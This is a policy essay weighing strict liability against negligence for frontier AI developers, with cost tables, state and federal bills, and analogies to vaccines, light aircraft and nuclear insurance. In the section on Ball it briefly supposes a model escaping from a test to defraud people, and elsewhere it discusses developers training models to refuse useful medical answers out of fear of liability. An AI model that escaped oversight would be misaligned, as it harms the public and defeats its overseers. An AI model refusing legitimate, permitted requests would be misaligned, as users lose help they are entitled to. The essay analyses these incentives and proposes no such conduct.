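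Strict liability could also encourage developers to develop new precautions. According to the Lawfare article that Weil answered in 2024, courts generally treat a company's failure to follow industry standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A developer that follows them is therefore fairly safe from a negligence suit, and Weil argues that only strict liability gives it a reason to look for better precautions.

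Suppose a developer thinks of a new safety test that would cost $1 million and have a 10 percent chance of revealing a fault. Fixing the fault would cost $20 million, and leaving it unfixed would create a 5 percent chance of $1 billion in damage. A strictly liable developer would run the test, because testing and fixing cost $3 million on average, while skipping the test costs $5 million. Under negligence, if no other company runs such a test, skipping it probably costs the developer nothing.

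The gap between strict liability and negligence is somewhat narrower because a court applying negligence can find a whole industry careless, as Judge Learned Hand's court did in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. But radios were already on sale, and a jury would be much less likely to blame a developer for not inventing a test that didn't exist yet.

Weil also accepts that safety research is partly a public good. A developer that discovers a better way to control its models may help its competitors as much as itself, so even a strictly liable company will do less of this research than society needs. He suggests prizes, subsidies and government funding to make up the difference.

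### When the model's behavior is the evidence

The Future of Life Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer's decisions about design, training and safety are "locked inside" its labs. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule is meant to solve this problem within negligence law. It builds on the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", under which a jury may infer carelessness if the accident is of a kind that usually involves it. Some courts apply that doctrine only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks control is weak evidence of whether an AI developer was careless, so he would look instead at what the model did.

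He considers a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker one would let the water families reach a jury without expert witnesses or internal documents, but jurors still undecided about whether the developer had been careless would have to find for it. The stronger one reverses the burden of proof, so the developer would lose unless it persuaded the jury that it had been careful.

Either version would matter most to victims who cannot find an expert to testify. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent organizations that test models for dangerous capabilities. Some may still own shares in their old employers, and the organizations rely on those companies for access to the models. He thinks few of these experts might be willing to testify against a frontier developer.

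The rule would do less for victims of the hacking gang, because a model that writes a program on request has not obviously malfunctioned. Its reasoning is also weaker for the accidents that worry Weil most. Ramakrishnan argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed the risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. If science could not have predicted the behavior, no precaution would have revealed the risk, and the developer knew of it only if it knew that its model might do something unpredictable. Jurors might blame the developer anyway, and negligence would then work much like strict liability.

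### A developer that can lose only $5 billion

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be worse than negligence at preventing the largest disasters. Under strict liability, a developer that cannot pay for a disaster loses everything no matter how careful it was, whereas under negligence its precautions might protect it from liability. In his example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and it can choose among three safety programs or do nothing.

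The table shows what each choice costs the developer under strict liability and what it costs society. It assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, that each program's price is its full cost, and that victims always sue and prove causation.

| Safety spending | Risk of disaster | Expected harm | Society's total cost | Developer's expected payment | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
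| $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off if the developer spent $200 million on safety, but a strictly liable developer spends $10 million, because each dollar beyond that saves it less than a dollar.

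Under negligence, a developer that meets the court's standard owes nothing. If courts require the $50 million program, the developer can comply for $50 million or choose the $10 million program and face a total cost of $60 million. It complies, so the risk is half what it would be under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's argument holds up to this point, but only narrowly. If the $50 million program's price were added to that of the $10 million program, complying would also cost $60 million, and the developer would have no reason to prefer it.

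But Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the $200 million program, which is wrong on his own figures. Even a developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million, so it won't spend $200 million to avoid liability. If courts required the $200 million program, the developer would spend only $10 million, as it would under strict liability. Courts would therefore get more safety from this company by requiring $50 million of precautions than by requiring the full $200 million that society needs.

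The result also depends on how much the developer has to lose. With the same harm and the same programs, companies of different sizes would spend these amounts:

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require $50 million | Negligence, if courts require $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $10 million | $50 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $50 million |
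| $35 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| $50 billion | $200 million | $50 million | $200 million |

Negligence makes the developers with $5 billion and $35 billion more careful than strict liability does, but only if courts set the right standard of care for each. Strict liability makes the developer with $50 billion more careful than negligence does if courts set the standard too low. Nobody knows the right standard for frontier AI, and strict liability does not require courts to determine it.

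Juries don't announce a standard in advance, so Ramakrishnan's argument amounts to saying that each extra precaution improves a developer's chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. Suppose the developer with $5 billion would certainly lose its case if it spent $10 million. Spending $50 million would then be worthwhile only if it raised the developer's chance of winning above 60 percent.

Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule makes such odds unlikely. He describes the developer's remaining chance of escaping liability under it as meaningful but small. A small chance might be enough for a company with $7.5 billion, which would spend the $50 million for a chance of about 7 percent, but not for one with $5 billion. The rule that helps victims prove carelessness therefore removes much of the advantage he claims for negligence in the largest disasters.

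Ramakrishnan also argues, independently of these figures, that strict liability would weaken the influence of lawyers within AI companies. Under negligence, a developer's general counsel can tell managers that following the best safety practices might save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, the lawyers would lose that argument, and he expects engineers and businesspeople, who may worry less about risk, to make more of the decisions. The lawyers could still argue that precautions make a disaster less likely, but the prospect of legal protection might persuade managers who don't believe in the danger.

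A developer could also become more reckless after a disaster if it expected to lose everything at trial. The trial might be years away, and in the meantime the company could rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence might reduce this temptation, because the developer would have a better chance of winning and would not want to look reckless to the jury.

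Weil would address the insolvency problem differently, by charging developers before a disaster through compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. If either worked, the amount a developer paid would no longer depend only on what it could afford after a disaster, and Ramakrishnan's example would be much weaker. The ARCH Act includes neither, so the objection applies to it in full.

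### The risk of finding out

Liability gives developers a reason not to test their models, because victims can use a bad result as evidence of causation and of what the company knew. Manufacturers of toxic chemicals have long had the same incentive. Regulators can force many of them to test their products and report the results, but Ramakrishnan notes that frontier AI has no comparable regime.

Strict liability solves only part of the problem, because evidence that the developer knew of the danger could still lead to punitive damages or persuade jurors to award more for pain and suffering. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of causation would become even more damaging, because the developer could no longer defend itself by proving it had been careful.

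In the example of the $1 million test, suppose that victims could prove causation only half the time if the developer skipped the test. Skipping it would then cost a strictly liable developer $2.5 million on average instead of $5 million. Testing and fixing the fault would still cost $3 million, so the developer would skip the test. Weil's argument about inventing precautions therefore works only if victims can usually prove what harmed them.

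Developers have a similar reason to publish a model's weights, since victims would then have no logs. Negligence also gives developers a reason not to publish, because a jury could decide that the release was itself careless. Ramakrishnan points out that strict liability gives them no such reason, because the victims' case would not depend on whether the release was reasonable.

Negligence also gives developers a reason to test, since they can cite good results in their defense, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. A cynical company would respond by running the tests it expected to pass. Ramakrishnan concludes that the incentive to stay ignorant is worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another.

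He suggests four kinds of legislation that might help. A developer that a victim has successfully sued could face extra damages or penalties in either of two situations:

- it had not discovered and disclosed the incident, or had not made a reasonable effort to do so;
- it had not hired independent experts to look regularly for that kind of risk.

After a catastrophe, the company's directors and officers could also have to pay from their own money if the company had not used such experts, or had not taken a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the disaster.

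The first proposal would improve the odds in the testing example, because a developer that stayed ignorant would pay more when victims won. Personal liability would matter most when the company cannot pay. A director's savings would cover almost none of a $200 billion loss, but the fear of losing them might affect a vote on whether to release a model. A legislature could add any of these measures to negligence or strict liability, though Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

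### What a lawsuit brings out

A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to investigate the defendant, and sometimes discovers things regulators and the public didn't know. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that this favors negligence, because plaintiffs have less reason to look for carelessness if they don't have to prove it. Ramakrishnan takes the argument seriously, and cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped bring about car recalls, partly because plaintiffs hired engineers to study the designs.

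His malfunction rule would give up some of this benefit, since victims could win without investigating. He accepts this because he thinks it would arguably be wrong to make people with good claims spend more time and money on their cases just so the public can learn something. He also expects many plaintiffs to investigate anyway, because juries give more to victims of outrageous conduct. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release. Other complaints against the company make similar allegations, which no court has tested.

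Defenders of strict liability can use the same reply. Punitive damages would still require proof of malice or recklessness, so a plaintiff seeking them would have to investigate the developer just as thoroughly. Many victims would settle for compensation instead, but a settlement can keep the evidence private under either rule. *Garcia* settled before a jury heard what the companies knew.

Negligence also requires courts to draw an exact line between careful and careless conduct. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small, unbiased errors in where courts draw it substantially distort how careful companies are. A company just below the line pays for all the harm and one just above it pays for none, so a developer that is unsure where the line is may spend too much to stay safely above it. If the line is too expensive to reach, as in the example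 of the $200 million program, the developer may not try. Strict liability has no such line, so a developer that can afford to pay damages saves a little more with each improvement in safety.

### How companies have responded so far

No American state has made frontier developers strictly liable, so nobody can compare their behavior under the two rules. Evidence from other industries is indirect. Ramakrishnan quotes a review which found that reputational damage from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they have to pay. A developer that sells to hospitals and banks can suffer such damage long before it goes bankrupt. If reputation is also the stronger deterrent for AI companies, the most effective rule may be the one under which lawsuits reveal the most about a company, and the amounts in the tables above matter less than they seem to.

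Chatbot companies have changed their products since the first suits. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raine family sued. Character.AI announced in October 2025, a year after Megan Garcia sued, that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. How much the lawsuits contributed is unclear, because regulators, legislators and journalists were also criticizing both companies. The suits combined negligence with strict products liability, so they don't show which kind of claim the companies feared more. The companies were also reacting to deaths that had already happened, which is easier than preventing a disaster that has no precedent.

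Developers might also respond to strict liability by leaving dangerous work to companies with too few assets to be worth suing. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins reported that small companies had multiplied in industries whose workers risked diseases that appear years after exposure, and concluded that businesses were shifting dangerous work in this way. Training a frontier model costs far too much for a shell company, but giving an existing model dangerous new abilities can be much cheaper, so a developer might prefer to let a small, independent company do that part.

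## Would strict liability hold back useful AI?

Strict liability reduces harm partly by making companies do less of a risky activity. A developer that must pay whenever its pump-control agents flood a factory will sell fewer of them, which Shavell counts as an advantage. But strict liability also discourages uses of AI that help far more people than they hurt, and critics fear that developers would drop those too.

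### The price of a useful answer

Ramakrishnan argues that a strictly liable developer pays for all the harm its models cause but receives only part of the benefit. One of his examples is a chatbot that people ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Most of them want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to cause one.

Suppose an AI model's answers to certain questions are worth $100 million a year to users, earn the developer $10 million, and contribute to $20 million of harm. Society is $80 million better off with the answers. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million a year on them, so it would train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing if a court thought answering was reasonable, and the model would go on answering. Developers can control such behavior fairly well through training examples and written principles. Anthropic already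 warns against "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability" in its published principles.

The developer could cut the cost by making the chatbot safer instead of refusing everyone. If a $3 million system for spotting distressed users reduced the harm to $5 million, the strictly liable developer would make $2 million and keep answering. Strict liability could then produce a safer chatbot than negligence would, because the developer would build the system whether or not a court required it. If no such safeguard exists, the developer would refuse everyone, and users would lose the useful answers.

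In Ramakrishnan's other examples, one model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal from it. Another speeds up e-mail, which lets a criminal send malware to many more computers. A university carelessly fine-tunes a third to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Each model was a but-for cause of the harm, so its developer would have to pay if strict liability covered all such harms. He thinks virtually every court would reject that result for the programming and e-mail models, and he is surely right.

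His malfunction rule would help the family of a user whom a chatbot had urged to kill himself. He contrasts this with a lawyer who asks a chatbot research questions about suicide and then uses the answers to kill himself. Making the developer pay in that case would discourage it from offering a useful service.

The problem is worse for general-purpose models than for a program that only reads X-rays, because developers cannot foresee most of the ways people will use or alter a general-purpose model. This also makes the risk hard to insure. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's supreme court declined to hold makers of pumps and valves for navy ships liable for asbestos in other companies' parts, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against the hazards of everything people used with their products.

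An English judge gave the classic reply in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), after sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack. He reasoned that if the engine could not earn enough to pay for the damage, it was harmful to the public and ought to be suppressed. Ramakrishnan, who cites the case, thinks this puts too much faith in markets, since liability has probably driven some very beneficial products, such as vaccines, off the market. He adds that liability affects which customers a company serves. A developer that fears suits over users' mental health might sell only to businesses, even if consumers would benefit just as much.

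### Paying for benefits separately

Shavell and Weil both accept that companies may not be paid for all the good they do, but would deal with this outside the courts. Shavell recommends strict liability for the harm and a subsidy for the benefit. Weil suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that brings benefits companies aren't paid for.

Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change what a model refuses. If the government gave the developer in the medicine example $50 million a year, the company would be richer whether or not its model discussed doses, and answering would still cost it $10 million. Only a payment of more than $10 million that depended on the answers would change its decision. Someone would have to design similar payments for code, diagnoses, legal research and everything else the model does. He doubts that a legislature will do this soon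 or would have the expertise.

He also considers having the government cover the damages after a verdict. That would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and he sees no sense in making victims win a lawsuit before they can claim from it.

His answer is persuasive about particular features of a model, but less so about how much of an activity a company takes on, which was Shavell's concern, because a subsidy for each model trained or patient served would affect that. Governments also already pay for some benefits one at a time. A public health insurer could pay enough for each AI-assisted diagnosis to cover the expected damages, though nobody is in a position to do the same for programming lessons.

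Negligence doesn't protect every useful product either. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy points out, while discussing negligence, that the threat of liability can deter reasonable designs as well as unreasonable ones. Ramakrishnan agrees that trials are expensive and juries make mistakes. He wants judges to dismiss many claims early by ruling that the developer owed no duty or that no reasonable jury could find it careless. His case for negligence therefore depends on judges being good at spotting which claims threaten useful products.

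### The telephone comparison

In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, companies compared their models to electrical wires, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that no technology provider can guarantee that nobody will misuse its product. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that, partly because of that fight, state bills on frontier AI have since focused more on transparency and less on liability.

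In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball points out that American law largely protects phone, electricity and internet companies from suits over their customers' misuse. The victim of a telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Ball expects AI to become a similar technology, with so many uses that holding developers liable for misuse would come close to holding them liable for everything people do. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, and asks whether a person who sells the water should be liable for whatever the buyers do with it.

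But a model, unlike a phone line, writes the fraudulent e-mail or the attack program itself, and its developer can train it to refuse. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries he lists are among the most heavily regulated in the country, which frontier AI is not. Under his proposal, developers would get protection from misuse claims only in return for accepting private oversight.

Ball's argument would not help the developer much in the original water disaster, because no customer misused the agent. He thinks that OpenAI could and likely should be liable if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. His argument matters far more to the hacking gang's victims, because they would be suing over the kind of misuse he has in mind.

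Some of his other objections apply to negligence as much as to strict liability. In *Where We Are Headed Part II*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he worries that jurors would see an injured person in front of them while the benefits of AI stayed abstract. Jurors are asked to weigh those benefits only under negligence. If they undervalue them, a negligence trial would often end with the same award as a strict liability trial but take longer and cost more, and Ramakrishnan's main reason for preferring negligence would be much weaker.

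Ball also expects plaintiffs to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent from a Chinese startup, ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business used Manus and someone got hurt, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had done to cause the harm. The ARCH Act would write this pattern into law for disasters, since only frontier developers would be liable under it. Ball adds that one bad ruling could set American companies back months in their competition with China.

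Weil thinks such fears are overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, he argues, companies will have very strong reasons to invest in it even after paying for the harm it causes. This is a good reply to the claim that strict liability would stop AI development, but it doesn't address the medicine example, in which the developer stays in business and drops a feature that many people need.

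### Small firms and conflicting state laws

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes more practical objections in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). When he wrote, more than 1,000 AI bills were under consideration, most of them in the states. If dozens passed, he argues, companies that sell one product nationwide would have to hire lawyers to track them all, which large developers can afford and small ones often can't. He also doubts that judges and state officials understand the technology well enough, and he thinks norms about AI are too unsettled for tort law to be the main way of regulating it. He would rather Congress barred the states from substantive regulation of AI.

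Weil replies that disagreement about the dangers of AI is a reason to use liability, because liability doesn't require anyone to settle the question in advance. He adds that the basic rules of negligence differ little between states and that strict liability has no compliance rules that could differ, so a developer has the same incentive to make its models safe wherever it operates. He would also accept a federal liability law.

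Weil is right that strict liability in one state is much less disruptive than a safety rule in one state. Suppose only New York, with about 6 percent of the population, adopted strict liability, and a model's expected harm was $100 million spread evenly across the country. The developer would expect to pay at most about $6 million more. If New York instead required every model to pass a certain test, a company selling one model everywhere would have to meet that requirement for all its customers. But Weil exaggerates how uniform state liability laws would be. The bills in New York and Rhode Island already differ over who is liable, which victims can sue and what defenses developers have, and H 8052 would take away some existing negligence claims.

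Several critics say such laws would favor large companies. Lyons's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) argues that special penalties for AI would deter people from using it and help well-resourced companies at the expense of startups and nonprofits. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, by a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that small developers can't easily keep their products out of particular states or pass the costs on to consumers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, grants that a federal law overriding state rules could spare small firms high compliance costs. According to Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork*, Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill partly because of the burden on smaller firms. But much of the evidence in this debate, including that veto,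 concerns duties companies would have to carry out in advance, so it shows little about a law that only makes companies pay for harm.

Strict liability would also cost small firms money through insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that the standard case for strict liability leaves out the added cost of compensating people under expanded liability. Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that, by most estimates, victims receive only about half the compensation awarded in tort litigation, and the rest goes to lawyers and other costs.

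The ARCH Act and New York's A8833 would exempt most small firms because both cover only companies that have carried out very large training runs. Ball warns that such thresholds end up covering smaller companies as the frontier advances. This is a fair criticism of the ARCH Act, whose threshold counts only computing operations, which get cheaper every year. A8833 also requires that training cost more than $100 million, so cheaper computing alone would not bring a small firm under it. Rhode Island's H 8052 has no threshold, so the objection applies to it in full.

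Strict liability could still hurt exempt firms by making their suppliers more cautious. The ARCH Act would stop a developer from making its customers cover the damages it owes, so a developer worried about a risky customer could only charge more, impose safety conditions or refuse to sell. A startup that automates water plants might find no frontier developer willing to supply it.

### Models that anyone can download

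The gap between what a developer earns and the good its model does is widest when the developer publishes the weights. It may collect nothing from most of the people who use the model, yet strict liability could make it pay for harm they cause. Ramakrishnan says publication benefits the public by letting outside researchers study how the model works, letting users keep their data to themselves, and reducing a few large companies' control over the technology. His point that a dangerous release can help defenders more than attackers would also grow stronger as such models became more common.

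Ball thinks any liability rule would in practice be strict for published models. A company that hosts its own model can always do more to prevent misuse than one that publishes it, so a plaintiff could always name a precaution that the publisher had not taken. If he is right, replacing negligence with strict liability would cost these developers less than it seems, because they would already be losing negligence suits.

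It is hard to say whether strict liability would lead developers to publish more or fewer downloadable models, because expected damages would rise but victims would often still have no logs to use as evidence. The effect would also differ by country. American courts can't easily collect from a Chinese developer, so American companies might publish fewer models while people kept downloading dangerous ones from elsewhere.

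### What the narrower bills would leave alone

Ramakrishnan uses most of these examples to argue against strict liability for all harms, a broader rule than Weil or the Future of Life Institute wants. The table shows what would happen to the developer under that rule and under two narrower bills.

| Example | Strict liability for all harm | ARCH Act | New York A8833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user kills himself with information about doses | Pays | Pays only if its models cause 100 deaths in a year | Does not pay, because the victim was a user |
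| A beginner learns to program and robs a crypto wallet | Pays | Pays only if the year's property damage passes $1 billion, and if theft counts | Does not pay, because the user intended the theft |
| A criminal sends malware faster | Pays | Pays only if the damage passes $1 billion or disrupts critical infrastructure | Does not pay, because the user intended the attack |
| A university fine-tunes a model carelessly and a patient dies | Pays | Pays only if its models cause 100 deaths in a year | Does not pay if the university could have anticipated the error |
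| A model suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis and a patient dies | Pays | Pays only if its models cause 100 deaths in a year | Does not pay if a careful doctor might have made the same mistake |

A8833 avoids nearly all the results that Ramakrishnan finds implausible, but the ARCH Act avoids them only while a developer's yearly totals stay low. A chatbot that gives hundreds of millions of people good medical answers could still contribute to 100 deaths in a year, and the medicine example would then fully apply. Legislators could prevent this by counting only deaths from a single event or a common fault in the model, but separate suicides linked to a chatbot over a year might then no longer qualify.

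The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) similarly recommends strict liability for only some AI harms, and possibly more lenient rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

Strict liability also discourages a developer less when the damage could exceed what it can pay. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $600 billion of damage, a company that can raise $15 billion expects to pay $15 million a year instead of $600 million, a minor expense for a business with billions in sales. The ARCH Act would therefore suppress few useful products, but it would also do little to prevent the largest disasters. Ball reaches a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, writing that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against extreme risks because managers tend to avoid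 thinking about them.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance and punitive damages to bring that bill closer to $600 million. As the bill approached that amount, the developer would take more care, but it might also drop more products that would have been useful because they were no longer worth the cost.

### Research spending and medical implants

Ball lists technologies that developed under limited liability, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches, cell towers and the internet. The list does not show that limited liability caused the innovation, and American launch companies still have to insure against injuries to people on the ground. A National Law Review commentary that shares Ball's concern about state AI laws concedes that the effects of liability on innovation are "not always straightforward".

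The best-known study, published in 1993 by the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, compared research spending relative to sales among American manufacturers that faced different expected liability costs in the early 1980s. Liability raised research spending by about 15 percent at the average level of liability cost and reduced it only at very high levels. A likely explanation is that moderate liability rewards companies for designing safer products, while very heavy liability makes some products not worth launching. Companies with many new products also attract more suits, which may partly explain the figures.

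Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who study the economics of innovation, have found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation in medicine. In 2017 they reported that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' malpractice liability, probably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that reduced their risk of being sued. Strict liability could similarly create demand for better monitoring tools and safer AI agents.

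Their 2022 study of medical implants is more worrying for AI. Vitek made jaw implants with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the few cents' worth of Teflon in each implant. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits began, and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patents on such materials did not fall significantly, since the suppliers had plenty of other customers.

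A frontier developer is in much the same position as DuPont. It sells a general-purpose input to small companies in risky fields, may earn little from each, and is the obvious company to sue if one of them goes bankrupt. Refusing a few such customers would cost it almost nothing, while the startup and the patients or towns it might have served would bear the losses. DuPont's experience also shows that a supplier can withdraw even when it usually wins in court. Negligence law could also lead AI developers to refuse customers if suits were frequent and expensive to defend. A strict liability law limited to disasters would produce far fewer suits.

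### Vaccines and light aircraft

Vaccines are a clear case of a product whose maker is not paid for all the good it does, because each vaccinated child also protects others. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales.

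Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families now claim first from a public fund, which is funded by a tax on each dose and pays for listed injuries without proof of fault. The act also blocks many suits against manufacturers. Ramakrishnan cites Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor, who credits this protection with reviving the market, encouraging research and partly stabilizing prices. The economist Amy Finkelstein studied the act together with two other policies that made vaccines more profitable. She found that companies started about 2.5 times as many clinical trials of new vaccines for diseases the policies affected as for similar diseases they did not. Her figure is an average for all three policies, so it does not isolate the effect of protection from suits.

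Many of the original suits blamed the vaccine for brain damage that later research mostly attributed to other causes, so part of the manufacturers' costs came from harm they had not caused. AI developers could face the same problem in suits over suicide, where a jury has to guess what would have happened without the chatbot. The comparison is weaker for a model that disables a water system, because the cause is usually clearer. Vaccine makers also received their protection only alongside a compensation fund, and the government already had to approve their products before sale. Frontier AI has no such fund or approval requirement.

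Light aircraft are a less certain example. American manufacturers' shipments of private and business planes fell from about 17,800 in 1978 to about 930 in 1994, and Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986. The industry blamed lawsuits, but high interest rates and a large stock of used planes also contributed. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, less than a sixth of the peak. The economic boom of the late 1990s probably accounts for some of that recovery.

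In 2012, Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok studied the same law's effect on safety by comparing planes before and after they passed the 18-year limit. Once owners could no longer sue the manufacturer, their planes had fewer accidents, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. By the same logic, a utility that expected the developer to pay for any disaster might supervise its agents less closely, though its customers could still sue it for negligence. Unlike pilots, the people who drink the water can do nothing to make the agent safer.

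The 18-year limit suggests that AI laws could include a similar limit for developers that publish their model weights. Aircraft makers were paying damages over planes they had sold decades earlier and could no longer change. Developers that publish their weights are in a similar position because they can't withdraw copies that others have downloaded. A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it at any time, so it has little need for such a limit.

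Any estimate of how strict liability would affect investment in AI is still a guess. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading companies and their partners are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new systems, and they have kept spending as suits over chatbots multiplied, though those suits involve small sums by comparison. Europe may provide the first real test once its revised Product Liability Directive applies, since economists could compare what companies release there and in the United States.

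## Should liability be capped, insured or waived instead?

The ARCH Act would make a frontier developer liable for the whole cost of a catastrophe, but a developer that can raise $15 billion could pay no more than that. Some researchers would therefore cap what a developer owes and make sure insurers, other developers or the government can pay. Illinois and California have considered bills that would instead protect developers from some suits in return for safety measures.

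### How nuclear power does it

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to attract private investment in nuclear power by limiting what a plant's owner could owe after an accident. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024). If a reactor accident harms the public today, the money comes from these sources in turn:

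- The plant's own insurance policy pays up to $500 million.
- The owners of all large reactors then share the remaining cost equally, whichever reactor failed. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor but no more than $24.7 million a year, so a full payment would run into a seventh year.
- After that, the owners' liability ends, and victims depend on Congress to vote more money.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 reactors in the scheme, which puts the industry's share at about $15 billion. Adding the first $500 million and a 5 percent surcharge that the owners may also owe brings the total to a little over $16 billion.

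*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) treats the government as the insurer of all damages above the Price-Anderson Act's liability cap and recommends a similar structure for AI catastrophes. In return, the government could demand security measures, disclosure and contributions from developers. But the act only commits Congress to review a nuclear accident and do what it considers necessary, which doesn't guarantee payment above the cap. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap, then $560 million, partly because of that commitment.

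The act imposes strict liability only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", in which case owners give up the defense that they were careful. The commission has never declared one, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Otherwise state law decides who is liable. Insurers paid roughly $71 million in claims and legal costs after that accident, according to PPC Land (2026), so no accident has ever tested the industry's shared fund or the promise from Congress. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that the government has made a modest profit on the scheme, but that is weak evidence that it charged enough for the risk.

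The industry fund would work differently for AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them had to raise $15.5 billion, each would owe $3.1 billion. A developer would have a strong reason to watch its competitors' safety practices, but it would pay only a fifth of the fund's cost after its own disaster.

Weil also told Politico that scientists understand fairly well which regulations prevent nuclear accidents, but that no such agreement exists for AI. Without comparable regulation, he said, government cover for the largest risks would be like "giving up on policy for mitigating those risks".

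### Trout's cap

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adapts the nuclear scheme to AI. He proposes that developers of frontier models carry strict, limited and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators might identify these events by the amount of damage, the way the model failed, the kind of weapon involved or the system damaged.

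Because the definition includes events that could have been much worse, the food factory flooded by the pumping agent might be able to recover its $50 million without proving carelessness. A court would have to decide whether the flood could "easily" have become a catastrophe, but it wouldn't have to estimate the probability, which Weil's formula for punitive damages would require. The factory would receive only compensation. The ARCH Act, by contrast, would probably leave the factory's claim to existing law.

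Under exclusive liability, victims could sue only the developer. In the water case, the utility and the software firm would owe the families nothing, however carelessly they had set up the agent. Trout accepts this because he thinks developers can usually prevent these accidents at the lowest cost, especially as models become more autonomous. Having one defendant also reduces lawsuits and lets insurers calculate their maximum loss. But the utility would lose much of its reason to keep an engineer on duty.

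Trout argues that a cap weakens deterrence less than it seems to, since a company can't lose more than it has. He would set the cap well above what developers could pay themselves and require them to insure up to it. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also suggests that raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers scale back their activity without taking more care. He offers no data for that figure, which is far beyond what insurers now cover.

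Compulsory insurance is also meant to correct the winner's curse, in which the companies most willing to build a dangerous model are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $15 billion of damage, but its developer believes the chance is one in 100,000. The developer would expect liability to cost it $150,000 a year. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge at least $15 million a year, which the developer would have to pay.

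Insurers might also supervise developers directly. Trout expects insurers to pool their money to cover such large risks, as nuclear insurers did. A pool with no competitors can pay for safety research and inspections without a rival benefiting for free or luring away its customers. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. After one utility ignored warnings, the operators' own association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, took them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

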